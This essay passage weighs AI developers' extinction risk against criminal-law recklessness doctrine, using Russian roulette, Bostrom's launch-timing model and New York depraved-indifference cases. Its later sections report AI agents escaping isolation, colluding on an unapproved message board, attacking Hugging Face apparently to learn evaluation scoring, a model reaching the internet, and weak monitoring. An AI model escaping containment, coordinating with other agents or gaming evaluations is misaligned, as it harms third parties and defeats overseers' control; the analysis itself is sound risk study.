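Courts are also used to judging risks whose odds are unknown. Register could not have stated the odds that his shot would kill Marvin Lindsey, and the New York lawyer could not have said how likely his gas was to explode. Russian roulette is unusual because its odds are known. A defendant also cannot always escape liability by calling a risk small. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission, a person can count as aware of a "substantial" risk under Australia's federal criminal code even if he thought it minor, provided a reasonable observer would have called it substantial.

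So the lack of known physical odds helps the developer, but less than it first seems to. It makes it harder to prove how grave a danger he knew he was creating and, in places like California, to prove the danger itself. It does little to show that he was unaware of any danger. If more research could narrow the range of estimates, his uncertainty is also a reason to wait, just as the man with the borrowed revolver ought to look before he fires.

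### One pull or thirty-five

The player in the standard example pulls the trigger once. AI companies keep releasing models and training stronger ones, so a risk that seems tolerable each time may not be tolerable in total.

In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on AI safety at OpenAI, wrote on his blog about his "Faust parameter", named after the scholar who sold his soul for knowledge. It is the highest probability of existential catastrophe that a person would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Aaronson said his own might be as high as 2 per cent. That figure was for a single gamble with an enormous reward. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström has warned that risks accumulate if developers take a new one with every release.

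Small risks can accumulate quickly over repeated releases. If each release carries an independent 2 per cent risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 35 releases is 1 − 0.98³⁵, or about 51 per cent. To keep the total risk for all 35 to Aaronson's 2 per cent, a developer would have to limit the risk of each release to about 0.06 per cent, or one in 1,700.

The word "independent" matters a great deal. Each gun in the table below has a 2 per cent chance of firing on the first pull, and someone pulls the trigger up to 35 times.

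| The gun | Risk on the first pull | Risk on the 35th pull, after 34 clicks | Total risk over 35 pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cartridge in 50 chambers, with a new spin before every pull | 2% | 2% | 51% |
| One cartridge in 50 chambers, with a single spin at the start | 2% | 6.25% | 70% |
| Equally likely to be empty or to have one cartridge in 25 chambers, with a new spin before every pull | 2% | 0.8% | 38% |
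| One gun picked from 50, of which one is full and the rest are empty | 2% | 0% | 2% |

The first gun resembles a series of unrelated accidents, in which every model has new flaws. The last resembles a danger that depends on one hidden fact, such as whether the training methods that all the companies use produce systems that will turn on people. A developer who is 98 per cent sure that the methods don't do this faces a total risk of 2 per cent, however many models he releases. If the first model doesn't turn on people, he knows that the later ones won't either.

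With the second gun, every click makes the next pull more dangerous. Malone's sixty per cent is calculated this way. AI development could follow the same pattern for a different reason, if each model is more capable than the last and so can do more harm. The third gun combines independent accidents with a single hidden fact, which is whether it is loaded. Thirty-four clicks are quite good evidence that it is empty, and the risk of the next pull has fallen by more than half, but the risk over the whole series is still 38 per cent.

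Real releases are unlikely to match any of these guns exactly, and the hidden-fact case is less reassuring than the table suggests. Systems with bad goals might turn on people only when they are strong enough to succeed. In that case weak models would be harmless whether or not the training methods were sound. The total risk would still be 2 per cent, but the first 34 safe releases would give no evidence about whether the methods were sound. A long record of safe releases is good evidence about systems like those already released, but much weaker evidence about a system that can do things none of them could.

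Malone's judges added up the risk of all three trigger pulls instead of considering the third alone. A company committed to a long series of releases should likewise answer for their total risk. But the company has months between releases to investigate the danger, whereas Malone did nothing between pulls to find out where the cartridge was.

### Learning between releases

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) separates two risks, which he measures per month of use and per unit of progress instead of per release. The first comes from running a model, and it accumulates for as long as the model is in use. The second comes from moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far capability advances, not on how long that takes. Slowing down therefore helps only if developers learn something in the extra time. Otherwise, it adds months of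 the first risk and leaves the second unchanged.

Safety research can lower the risk, because what developers learn now can protect every later model. In Gan's main scenario, a company that races at full speed from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything has a 75 per cent chance of causing an irreversible loss of human control. A company that first puts all its computing power into safety research, then resumes development while continuing that research, can reduce the risk to 8 per cent. Both figures follow from assumptions rather than measurements, and most of those assumptions are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

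The most important assumption is how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. Gan's scenario allows 30 months in total, so that a rival does not catch up. If safety research were less than about 57 per cent as productive as he assumes, no policy could finish in that time and keep the monthly risk under his ceiling.

The ceiling is less strict than it sounds. It is close to the 1 per cent a month for each company that the AI Futures Project gives as an example of a limit. At a constant rate, that is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 per cent a year. If five companies each ran at that limit, with independent risks, their combined risk would be about 45 per cent a year.

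Developers can also learn from near misses. *Safety Cases* (2024) considers a developer running many copies or components of an AI system, any of which might try to cause a catastrophe. It rejects the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which gave the 51 per cent above, partly because developers would react to a failed attempt. If they caught one system trying to copy itself out of the company's computers, they would presumably watch all similar systems more closely. The risk is then the chance that any system makes a competent attempt, multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds before the developers catch one. If the first is 30 per cent and the second is 10 per cent, the risk is 3 per cent.

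The same reasoning can apply from one release to the next, but only if the early failures are visible and people survive them. Some failures will appear only after release. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) argues that checks before release are unlikely to find every catastrophic risk, partly because the tools are immature and partly because a model can become more capable once it is in use. Most industries can tolerate such failures. Aircraft designers, for example, have learned a great deal from crashes because they and almost everyone else survived each one.

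After an irreversible loss of control, no one could correct the next model. The loss might also come without a near miss, if the first system to make a serious attempt succeeded, or if a system behaved well until people could no longer stop it. A developer who says he will learn as he goes is betting that the first serious failure will be small enough to survive and obvious enough to notice. He needs evidence for that as well as for the safety of his next model, and a run of uneventful releases provides very little of it.

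## What the risk is taken for, and who agreed to it

A surgeon who loses one patient in six at a last-resort operation may still be the best in the country. Most American courts would call a man a murderer if he killed a friend with one pull of the trigger at Russian roulette, which carries the same one-in-six risk. Since the odds are equal, the difference must come from what each took the risk for and whether the person in danger had agreed to it.

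Indian law explicitly considers whether there was an excuse for taking the risk. Its definition of murder includes killing by a person who knows that an act is so dangerous that it must in all probability cause death, and who does it "without any excuse for incurring the risk". The statute's example is a man who fires a loaded cannon into a crowd. The wording dates from 1860, and Parliament kept it in the code that came into force in 2024. A roulette player might fall outside this provision because death is not probable on a single pull, but he could hardly claim an excuse.

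The corresponding word in the Model Penal Code is "unjustifiable", and a good enough reason for taking the risk rules out manslaughter as well as murder. A developer whose reasons justified a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe would be guilty of neither crime. Because the lack of justification is part of the definition of recklessness, the prosecutor has to prove it.

On the usual reading of the Code, however, jurors decide for themselves whether the risk was justified, given what the defendant knew. A player who sincerely thinks an evening's excitement is worth a one-in-six chance of a death has made a mistake about values, which doesn't help his defense. A developer who thinks superintelligence would cure cancer is making a factual claim, and if he honestly believes it, jurors have to consider how much risk such a cure would be worth. Many developers would add that if they stop, a more careless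 company or a hostile government will build superintelligence first.

### Bostrom's risky operation

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who spent much of his career warning about the gamble, makes the most detailed case for it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He rejects Hunt and Yampolskiy's comparison by name and instead compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a bypass. Without the operation, the patient may live for some months, with a small but growing chance of dying each day. Having the operation makes him much more likely to die that day, but if he survives he gains many years of better health.

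Bostrom thinks everyone alive is in roughly this position. About 170,000 people die every day, and the rest of us will die within a few decades. A superintelligence that did what people wanted could find treatments for ageing as well as for particular diseases. He concludes that refusing to build it is not a safe choice, because it leaves everyone with a fatal condition.

He works this out on a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Let L₀ be the average number of years they have left without superintelligence, and L₁ the number they would have if it arrived and went well. Let *x* be the chance that it kills everyone at once. If nobody ever builds it, people can expect L₀ more years. If somebody launches it today, they get nothing with probability *x* and L₁ years with probability 1 − *x*, for an average of (1 − *x*)L₁. Launching gives the longer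 life expectancy when

(1 − *x*)L₁ > L₀, which is the same as *x* < 1 − L₀/L₁.

Bostrom sets L₀ at 40 years. For L₁ he supposes everyone would have the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. The highest worthwhile risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 per cent, whereas Aaronson would accept 2 per cent. If success added only 20 years, Bostrom's limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent, still twice the risk of one pull at Russian roulette.

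These figures are for an average person. The same formula gives quite different answers for people of different ages.

| Years left without superintelligence | Highest worthwhile risk if success adds 20 years | Highest worthwhile risk if success brings 1,400 years | Extra years needed to make a 10% risk worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 22% | 95% | 7.8 |
| 40 | 33% | 97% | 4.4 |
| 8 | 71% | 99% | 0.9 |

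The last column is the most useful for a developer who puts the risk at 10 per cent. At that risk, even the young would come out ahead on average if success gave everybody eight more years, so he doesn't need to believe in 1,400-year lives. This doesn't count any improvement in the quality of life. Bostrom calculates that if life after superintelligence were twice as good, the 33 per cent limit would rise to 67 per cent.

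But most people don't try to maximize their life expectancy. Under the formula, someone with 40 years left should be indifferent to a coin toss that either kills him tonight or doubles his remaining years. Bostrom accepts that few people would take that bet, even if they also got $10,000. In his later models, he gives each additional year less value than the one before and also discounts distant years. Both changes generally make early launches less attractive, but they don't eliminate the case for launching.

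### When to operate

The formula compares launching today with never launching. Bostrom's second model also allows for waiting, as a patient might wait for a better surgeon. It assumes that in each year of waiting, about one in forty people dies and safety research reduces the risk of launching by a fixed proportion.

Suppose the risk that superintelligence would kill everyone is 99 per cent today and falls by a tenth each year. Launching it now would give people an average of 14 more years of life, and never launching it would give them 40. Waiting just under 16 years would give them about 780, because the risk would by then be below 19 per cent and two-thirds of the people now alive would still be living. So even someone almost certain that launching today would kill everyone could have a selfish reason to want superintelligence eventually, as long as research makes it safer.

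Bostrom's equations also show when waiting stops being worthwhile. Let *m*₀ be the present death rate of 1/40 a year, *m*₁ the rate of 1/1,400 after a successful launch, and *k* the continuous rate at which research reduces the risk, which is about 0.105 if the risk falls by a tenth each year. The best time to launch is when the risk reaches

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k*) = 0.0243/0.130, or about 18.6 per cent.

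Before that point, another year of research saves more expected life than ordinary deaths take away, and afterwards it saves less. The figure is slightly higher than the one-in-six risk of Russian roulette, so Bostrom's disagreement with Hunt and Yampolskiy depends entirely on what people get in return for the risk.

A developer who puts the risk at 10 per cent is already below that threshold. On these assumptions he should launch at once, unless a year of research would cut the risk by about a fifth, to 8 per cent. Nobody knows whether it would. The answer also changes with the other assumptions. For instance, if the risk is 50 per cent and research achieves nothing, Bostrom's answer is to launch immediately when the future is not discounted, but never to launch when people discount it by 3 per cent a year.

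He doubts that research will go at a steady pace. He thinks developers can learn most about a system's dangers once they can test it, so delay is most valuable between building AGI and releasing it widely. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the initial risk is 20 per cent. If developers could skip those five years, the best plan would be to do so and then pause for about 1.3 years before launching.

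Bostrom's advice would let a company in a race hurry towards AGI, but not release whatever it had built as soon as it could. He also points out that safety tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans when a system fails. A company that rushes to build AGI and then ignores the test results can't defend itself by saying that speed was important.

Bostrom does not recommend any particular policy. He says his models leave out too much, and that a badly designed pause might move the work to places with weaker rules.

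### Another treatment

Before a dangerous operation, a patient would want to know whether drugs might work instead. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that "now or never" is a false choice. The two are among the most pessimistic writers on AI and think rushing to build superintelligence would kill everyone, including the sick people it was supposed to save. They would rather put the effort into gene therapy, cancer vaccines and AI systems built only for medical research. They also suggest preserving the brains of people who die in the meantime, in case later doctors can revive them.

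Bostrom's numbers can be used to test this argument. Suppose there is a chance *q* that these other methods would give people now alive the same 1,400 years. Never launching superintelligence then gives them 40 + 1,360*q* years on average. If superintelligence carries a 95 per cent risk, launching it now gives them 70 years on average, so never launching is better if *q* is above about 2 per cent. If the risk is 10 per cent, launching gives them 1,260 years, and *q* would have to be almost 90 per cent.

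So the argument is very strong for anyone who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's view of the danger, but much weaker against a developer who honestly puts the risk at 10 per cent. It works better as an argument against haste. Progress in ordinary medicine would reduce deaths during a delay, which strengthens the case for waiting even for people who eventually want superintelligence. Bostrom agrees, writing that it might make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI if we became confident that some treatment would cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years.

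Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. When he posted the paper on LessWrong, a forum where people have long argued about AI risk, one critic found this a strange omission from a paper that models safety research in so much detail. Bostrom replied that longevity medicine has made slow progress, that hardly anyone signs up to have their body or brain preserved, and that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could kill many people while they waited. These points are sensible, but they are impressions, and the length of the best delay depends heavily on them.

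Safer alternatives also matter to the charge of recklessness, because a great risk is hard to justify if a much smaller one would achieve the same thing. A developer who says he is racing to cure disease ought to be able to explain why a system designed only to cure disease would not be enough.

### What the averages leave out

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had a more basic objection. If we assume that only existing people's lives matter, and that only superintelligence can extend them very far, it follows almost automatically that we should gamble on it. He thought the choice of moral view decided the result and that the elaborate models obscured this. He also complained that Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" in his conclusion without adding that it is appropriate only on this view.

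Bostrom replied that the limitation is in his subtitle, "Mundane Considerations for Existing People". He claims only that the person-affecting view might deserve some weight within a more complicated view, not that it is correct. In earlier papers he had taken the opposite perspective, with future generations as the main concern. He also thinks governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live.

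That is a good defence of writing the paper, but it is less help to a developer, who needs a reason that justifies the risk once everything has been counted. A surgeon might correctly calculate that an operation was worthwhile for a patient's heart, but if he left out what it would do to the patient's brain, the calculation wouldn't justify operating.

Habryka asked readers to imagine earlier generations following the same reasoning. Suppose that in 1700 someone had invented a machine with a 95 per cent chance of killing everyone and a 5 per cent chance of giving them 1,400-year lives. Using it would have given people an average of 70 years, more than most of them had left, so under the simple formula they should have switched it on. Nobody would probably be alive today. A defender of the person-affecting view can reply that we would never have existed to miss anything. Some philosophers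 accept that answer, but most people would surely think that the people of 1700 had done something terrible.

The case for hurrying in Bostrom's timing model depends on giving future people almost no weight. Another LessWrong commenter reran the model on the assumption that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the launch moved from eight months away to 11 years away. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to about 1,008, and the risk at launch was about 6 per cent. Every launch in Bostrom's main table moved back by at least four years. The method is crude, as the commenter said, and where research makes no progress the sacrifice achieves nothing.

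The averages also don't show who gains and who dies. If superintelligence brought 1,400-year lives to one person in a hundred and did nothing for anyone else, average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 53.6, and any risk up to 25 per cent would be acceptable under the formula. At that limit, ninety-nine people in a hundred would face a one-in-four chance of death for no benefit to themselves.

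The formula also gives the same result for a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies and the certainty that one person in ten does. A developer who proposed to kill 800 million people to extend the lives of the rest would horrify people, however long the survivors lived. In some ways the gamble is worse, since it might leave nobody to rebuild. But it treats everyone alike and doesn't involve choosing victims.

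A commenter put an extreme version of this comparison to Bostrom, in which 97 per cent of people die so that the other 3 per cent can live for 1,400 years. He answered that the simple formula shows only when life expectancy rises, and that it would be "highly misleading" to call a 97 per cent risk acceptable on that basis. He also thought there might be reasons to treat killing people differently from allowing technology to progress. He may be right, but if such reasons count, they could also weigh against exposing people to the gamble, and his equations include none of them.

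In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the economics writer Nicholas Decker goes further than Bostrom and calls extinction "simply the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen". That reasoning would also excuse murder, since every murder victim, including Malone's, was going to die eventually. Bostrom's argument is better because he counts the years lost to premature death and justifies the risk only if people can expect to gain more years than they lose.

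People also disagree about whether delay harms anyone. One of Bostrom's defenders on LessWrong argued that if someone blocks a cure and he then dies of cancer, that person has harmed him. An opponent replied that the disease would have killed him, and that he would have missed out on a benefit. Nobody sues a scientist for retiring a year before she would have discovered a cure. Criminal law mostly supports the opponent's view. A company may well be held to have killed the people its system kills, but not those who die of old age because it never built superintelligence.

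Deaths from ageing still count. Surgeons knowingly risk killing patients to save them from diseases the surgeons did not cause, and we are grateful to them, but they usually get the patient's consent first.

### Asking the patient

Surgery is an awkward comparison for a developer, because an operation requires the patient's consent even when its odds and purpose are good. In 1914 the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault. The patient in that case said that she had agreed only to an examination under ether, and that the doctors had removed a tumour while she was unconscious. It would have made no difference if the operation had been good for her. Doctors can treat an unconscious patient without permission in an emergency, but only because he can't answer and may die before he wakes up. That exception doesn't fit AI development,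 because most people can be asked about it.

Consent is not always enough either. Malone was guilty of murder even though his victim told him to "go ahead". The boy was thirteen, but an adult's permission would probably not have been a defense, since American law rarely lets people consent to death or serious injury for the sake of a game. A surgeon needs a worthwhile purpose as well as the patient's agreement. If Bostrom is right about the benefits, an AI developer has the worthwhile purpose that Malone lacked, but does not have the agreement of the people put at risk.

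Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a passenger in a taxi with his two closest relatives. A bridge begins to lift in front of them, and the driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. The suggestion is mad, but the driver at least asks, and the passengers can refuse. Häggström accepts that AI might bring benefits much greater than five minutes saved, but its developers are putting eight billion people in danger and have asked very few of them, if any.

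In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complained that Bostrom's paper contained not a word about consent, and called the omission "shockingly elitist". The AI researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar point on LessWrong, arguing that the surgery analogy leaves out what the patient wants and has a utilitarian planner choose the date of the operation. Bostrom disagreed, writing that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but somebody can still work out the risks and benefits to help him make it, without taking a position on who should decide about AI.

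A patient would be glad to have Bostrom's figures, and it isn't elitist to calculate them. It would be quite different for a surgeon to decide from them that the operation was a good bet and operate without asking the patient. Bostrom can leave open the question of who decides because he is not building superintelligence, but a developer who goes ahead and builds it has made the decision himself.

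He might say that people would agree if he asked them. Decker believes that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in return for immortality. Häggström expects the opposite. He writes that the average person would not accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for a life of 1,000 years, and would more likely think the question absurd. Neither writer cites a survey on this choice. Häggström has pointed elsewhere to polls suggesting that most people in Western countries want to slow AI down, but those polls don't measure how people would answer if offered a longer life.

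Kulveit listed several things people care about besides the length and quality of their own lives. They want their children to be happy, they want to live in a world they understand, and they don't want the world to end. Bostrom answered the first two. Parents may want to wait for their children's sake, but children may want to hurry for their parents' sake, so family affection could roughly cancel out. And AI might explain the world to people who already find most of their technology mysterious. His reply has a large gap, because the gamble could end the world and he left the wish that it not end for a later paper, which he said he might never write.

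Even a correct guess about what people want is a poor substitute for asking them. A surgeon who operates on a conscious man without permission wrongs him, even if the man would have agreed. A developer also cannot treat the popularity of his products as consent, because using a chatbot does not amount to accepting a 10 per cent chance of extinction.

### Why everyone cannot have a veto

Requiring everyone's consent would remedy this, but people would never all agree, and some would have good reasons to refuse. If the risk of death were 40 per cent and survivors gained 20 years, someone with eight years left would more than double his life expectancy, to 16.8 years, while someone with 70 years left would lose 16. They could make separate choices about a risky operation, but a decision to build superintelligence would expose both of them to the risk.

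The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson described the general problem in 2006, as Häggström explains. If everyone a project might affect could veto it, hardly anyone could build an airport or a power station, and most of the technical progress that made people richer would have been impossible. Without a veto, people cannot opt out, and Hansson thinks it is then wrong to speak of informed consent. He has suggested elsewhere that exposing someone to a risk can be acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic is a plausible example, because drivers endanger each other, but nearly everyone benefits from the roads, and governments set rules that apply to all drivers. Superintelligence might also work to nearly everyone's advantage if the risk is 10 per cent and the benefits reach them, but nobody has yet set up a system to make sure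 they do.

Häggström agrees that a universal veto would go too far. He asks instead for collective consent, meaning a decision the population makes democratically. In 2025 he described elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it. In his reply to Bostrom he asked for the agreement of "a solid majority of the world's population".

That would be hard to arrange. There are no world elections, and an American government that licensed an American company would have no authority to consent for people in India or Nigeria. A treaty would cover more people, but many of the governments signing it would represent their citizens poorly. Voters would also have to decide without reliable odds. Their consent could still have value, since patients sometimes agree to experimental operations whose risks nobody knows, but the surgeon has to admit that he doesn't know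 them. Nor could a single vote cover every later system, because people who agreed to one on the basis of a 2 per cent risk would not thereby have agreed to a more powerful one that its developers thought five times as dangerous.

A majority can also be wrong to impose a risk on a minority. If two passengers in the taxi wanted to jump the bridge and the third begged the driver to stop, the driver should stop. Waiting would delay them by only five minutes, so it is easy to let the most cautious person decide. It is harder with AI, because a long ban would also affect people who never agreed to it, including someone with eight years left who thinks superintelligence is his only hope. His complaint is weaker than that of someone the gamble kills, since patients can't usually insist that their neighbours share the dangers of their treatment. But it is a real complaint, and since somebody will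 lose whatever is decided, a fair vote may be the best way to settle the question.

A developer who went ahead after such a vote, and kept within its terms, would look much less like a man pointing a revolver at a stranger, because he would be carrying out a decision that other people had a chance to refuse. Those who voted against it could still object that others had gambled with their lives, but their complaint would mainly be against the majority.

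## Whether precautions and shared danger show concern

Jose Maldonado stole a minivan in Brooklyn and fled from the police through heavy traffic. In about five minutes he ran three red lights, drove the wrong way down two one-way streets and kept crossing the centre line to get round slower cars. He just missed a woman on the crossing at the second red light, then hit and killed another woman, Violet Kryzak, at the third. A jury convicted him of depraved indifference murder.

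New York's highest court reduced Maldonado's crime to manslaughter by five votes to two. At oral argument, his lawyer said he wouldn't contest that Maldonado had been extremely reckless (New York Court of Appeals, *Oral Argument Transcript*, 2014). But witnesses had seen Maldonado swerve to avoid other cars and pedestrians. Rivera (2014), in *People v Maldonado*, held that someone who is trying not to hit people cannot be wholly indifferent to whether he hits them.

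The year before, the same court had upheld murder convictions against three intoxicated drivers. Martin Heidgen drove about two and a half miles the wrong way along a Long Island parkway, ignoring horns and signs. He crashed into a limousine taking a family home from a wedding, killing its driver and a seven-year-old girl. Two witnesses said his truck had seemed to follow them as they moved aside. Lippman (2013), in *People v Heidgen*, compared his driving to "a high speed game of chicken" and considered him as culpable as an intentional murderer. None of the three drivers had braked or swerved.

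Rivera relied on the formula, which New York's jury instruction also borrows, that a depravedly indifferent person "does not care how the risk turns out". Judge Robert Smith (2011), not the Judge Smith of *Feingold*, had written it in *People v Lewie*, a case about a mother.

Alicia Lewie repeatedly left her baby son with a man she knew was hurting him, and the man killed the boy. She had told a friend that she was scared of what she would find when she got home, and had told the man to shake a teddy bear instead of the child when he lost his temper. These remarks helped prove manslaughter because they showed that she knew of the danger. The judges threw out a second conviction, which required depraved indifference, because the same remarks showed that she cared what happened to her son, even if far too little.

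Under this rule, an executive who says that AI frightens him both harms and helps his legal position. Ruth, the developer who told a newspaper that her work had a 10 per cent chance of ending in extinction, gave prosecutors evidence that she was reckless. If she also sounded worried, the interview would help her against a charge of depraved indifference.

### Swerving without braking

Judge Pigott, who dissented from Rivera's opinion with one colleague, thought Maldonado's swerves proved very little. Maldonado was weaving through traffic to get away, and avoiding oncoming cars "simply shows that he was not suicidal". Pigott put more weight on what happened after Maldonado nearly hit the first woman, who had to dive out of his path. Maldonado didn't brake, and he kept accelerating towards the next crossing.

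Rivera replied that a man can want to escape and also want to avoid hitting anyone. She added that if dangerous driving were enough for murder, prosecutors could charge it after almost every fatal police chase. Both points are fair, but neither explains why Maldonado didn't brake. Swerving let him keep his speed, while braking would have reduced his lead, and he wasn't willing to accept that to protect the next pedestrian. Swerving around a pedestrian is still better evidence of concern than swerving around a truck, because hitting a pedestrian poses little danger to a man in a minivan.

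New York's judges have treated weaker efforts than this as evidence of concern. Zahira Matos came home to find that her partner had beaten her 23-month-old son, breaking his leg and several ribs. She made a splint from bandages and pieces of his crib, gave him ibuprofen and put him to bed. She did not call for help until about seven hours later, and he died. Ciparick (2012), in *People v Matos*, called her response a classic case of "far too little, far too late", but held that the prosecutors had not proved she was completely indifferent. Pigott, dissenting again, thought the jury could see the splint as a way to avoid taking the boy to hospital, where doctors might have asked who had hurt him.

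A lower court followed the same reasoning in 2020. A foster mother had treated a toddler's serious burns with ointment and bandages because she was afraid to go to hospital. According to the New York Appellate Digest's *The Depraved-Indifference Element of the Charged Offenses Was Not Supported* (2020), the judges found her care grossly inadequate but reduced her convictions.

On this approach almost any sincere precaution is a defence, since the prosecutor has to prove a complete absence of care. That may be a sensible limit on a crime that carries a life sentence, but it is a poor measure of blame, because a person can care slightly about strangers and still have an attitude about as bad as a killer's. The Model Penal Code uses the phrase "extreme indifference", which does not have to mean total indifference. In Alaska, precautions are only one of the four factors that jurors weigh.

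A lack of precautions can also mislead, because it suggests indifference only if the person recognized the danger. Judge Robert Smith dissented in Heidgen's case because he thought Heidgen was probably too drunk to know he was on the wrong side of the road. A driver who has not noticed the oncoming cars will not swerve, however much he cares about the people in them. Similarly, a developer who takes no precautions because he sincerely believes the danger is imaginary may be foolish without being callous.

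### What OpenAI and Anthropic have done

On 20 September 2026, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the controls it has since adopted. Frontier training now has no live internet connection, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company has also introduced safety cases, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. A model has to pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and then to release.

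Anthropic slowed down without an incident to prompt it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Dario Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and would hold back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse were better. All else being equal, slowing down before any incident shows more concern than slowing down after a near miss.

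The delay alone may not achieve much. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If a year of safety research cuts the risk by a tenth, as in one of Bostrom's scenarios, three extra days would reduce a 10 per cent risk to about 9.99 per cent.

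That small reduction would still save roughly 700,000 lives on average, because eight billion people are at risk. The comparison with speed is not quite fair to Anthropic. A driver who stops to repair his brakes is safer because the brakes work, not because he arrives later. If the company uses the six weeks well, what it learns could protect people much more than a three-day delay would.

The estimate bears more directly on how much Anthropic sacrifices by taking the precaution. If its own progress slips by only three days, it loses very little ground to its rivals, and a precaution that requires so little sacrifice is weak evidence of concern even when it works. Maldonado likewise sacrificed little by swerving. A company would show more concern by accepting a delay that might let a rival overtake it, although it would then want some assurance that the rival was not more careless.

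It is also unclear how well Anthropic's precautions work. METR accepted the company's "low" rating of the current risk, but in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that the company had left out of the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

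This is a serious criticism of the safeguards but weaker evidence about the attitude of the people behind them. Anthropic let outsiders see material that made it look worse, which a company that cared only about its reputation would have had good reason to avoid. If the managers now leave the monitoring as it is, they will be much harder to defend, because they can no longer say they thought it was good enough. Weak monitoring is tolerable for a weak model, but Anthropic intends to build stronger ones.

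California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported, over a July attack in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The allegation is not proof of what OpenAI's managers foresaw, and safeguards can be inadequate through incompetence rather than indifference.

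Given these measures, a New York prosecutor would almost certainly fail to prove that the two companies' leaders did not care at all, as the charge requires. But the measures don't establish whether the leaders care enough to escape the comparison with a Russian roulette player. To show that much concern, a precaution should protect people other than the developer, and the developer should have good reason to believe it will work and be willing to lose something for it. OpenAI's eleven-day halt does fairly well on the last point because it interrupted the company's most valuable work. A safety case does well only if someone inside the company can use it to stop a release.

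### Driving on after a warning

In *People v Bender*, Ceresia (2025) upheld Donald Bender's conviction for first-degree reckless endangerment, partly because he had carried on after every collision. On a busy road in upstate New York, Bender drove into a car on the back of a tow truck, got stuck there for several seconds, broke free and accelerated. He then rammed a minivan, drove off, flipped a sedan onto a fire hydrant and finally crashed into a house. Two of the five judges dissented, accepting that he had been reckless but finding too little evidence that he appreciated the danger.

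A warning can count against someone because it makes it harder for him to say that he did not know the risk, and because it gives him an opportunity to change course. In another decision, excerpted in the New York Appellate Digest, judges explained that prolonged brutality is better evidence of indifference than a short outburst because the attacker had time to regret what he was doing and show some care, and did not use it.

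OpenAI has had several such opportunities. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". According to Axios, it announced on 18 August a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. The research model with internet access followed a month later, along with the longer list of controls.

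The company stopped after each scare and came back with better protection, which Maldonado failed to do. However, the second escape from isolation came within about two months of the first, and the company was training again eleven days after it stopped. It matters more whether the repairs address what went wrong. METR thought the agents' main motive was to find out how the evaluation was scored. Cutting off the internet makes a similar attack harder, but it does not by itself change what the agents are trying to do.

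Restarting therefore does not prove indifference. A driver can reasonably get back on the road once he has fixed the fault, but he should wait if he does not yet understand it. The case against a developer grows stronger each time he responds to a warning only by blocking the particular route his system took.

Warnings can also come from insiders. In an older New York case that Lippman describes, a driver named Gomez mounted the pavement and killed a child. His passenger begged him to brake, but he kept accelerating and hit a second child. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was a similar plea, though about a harm that had not happened yet. A company can reasonably reject such a plea after considering the reasons for it, but a company that ignores the plea can hardly claim afterwards that it was not warned.

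### A danger the developer shares

Pigott discounted Maldonado's swerves around oncoming cars because a crash could have killed Maldonado too. The same doubt applies to almost everything a company does to prevent extinction. If a superintelligence killed everyone, it would kill the head of the company and his family too, so his precautions might be self-preservation. Precautions against smaller disasters, which would kill strangers and leave him unharmed, are better evidence that he cares about strangers, although fear of lawsuits could also explain them.

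The developer can cite the shared danger as a defence. Unlike a man who plays Russian roulette on somebody else, the head of an AI company is also risking their own life, and people who value their lives do not usually risk them on something they expect to fail.

South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal accepted a defence of this kind in the case of Jacob Humphreys, a retired railway worker who drove children to school near Cape Town. One morning in 2010 he had fourteen of them in his minibus when he came to a queue of cars at a level crossing with its warning lights flashing. He overtook the queue, went round the lowered boom and drove in front of a train. Ten children died. The trial judge found him guilty of murder on the basis of dolus eventualis, or accepting a death he foresaw.

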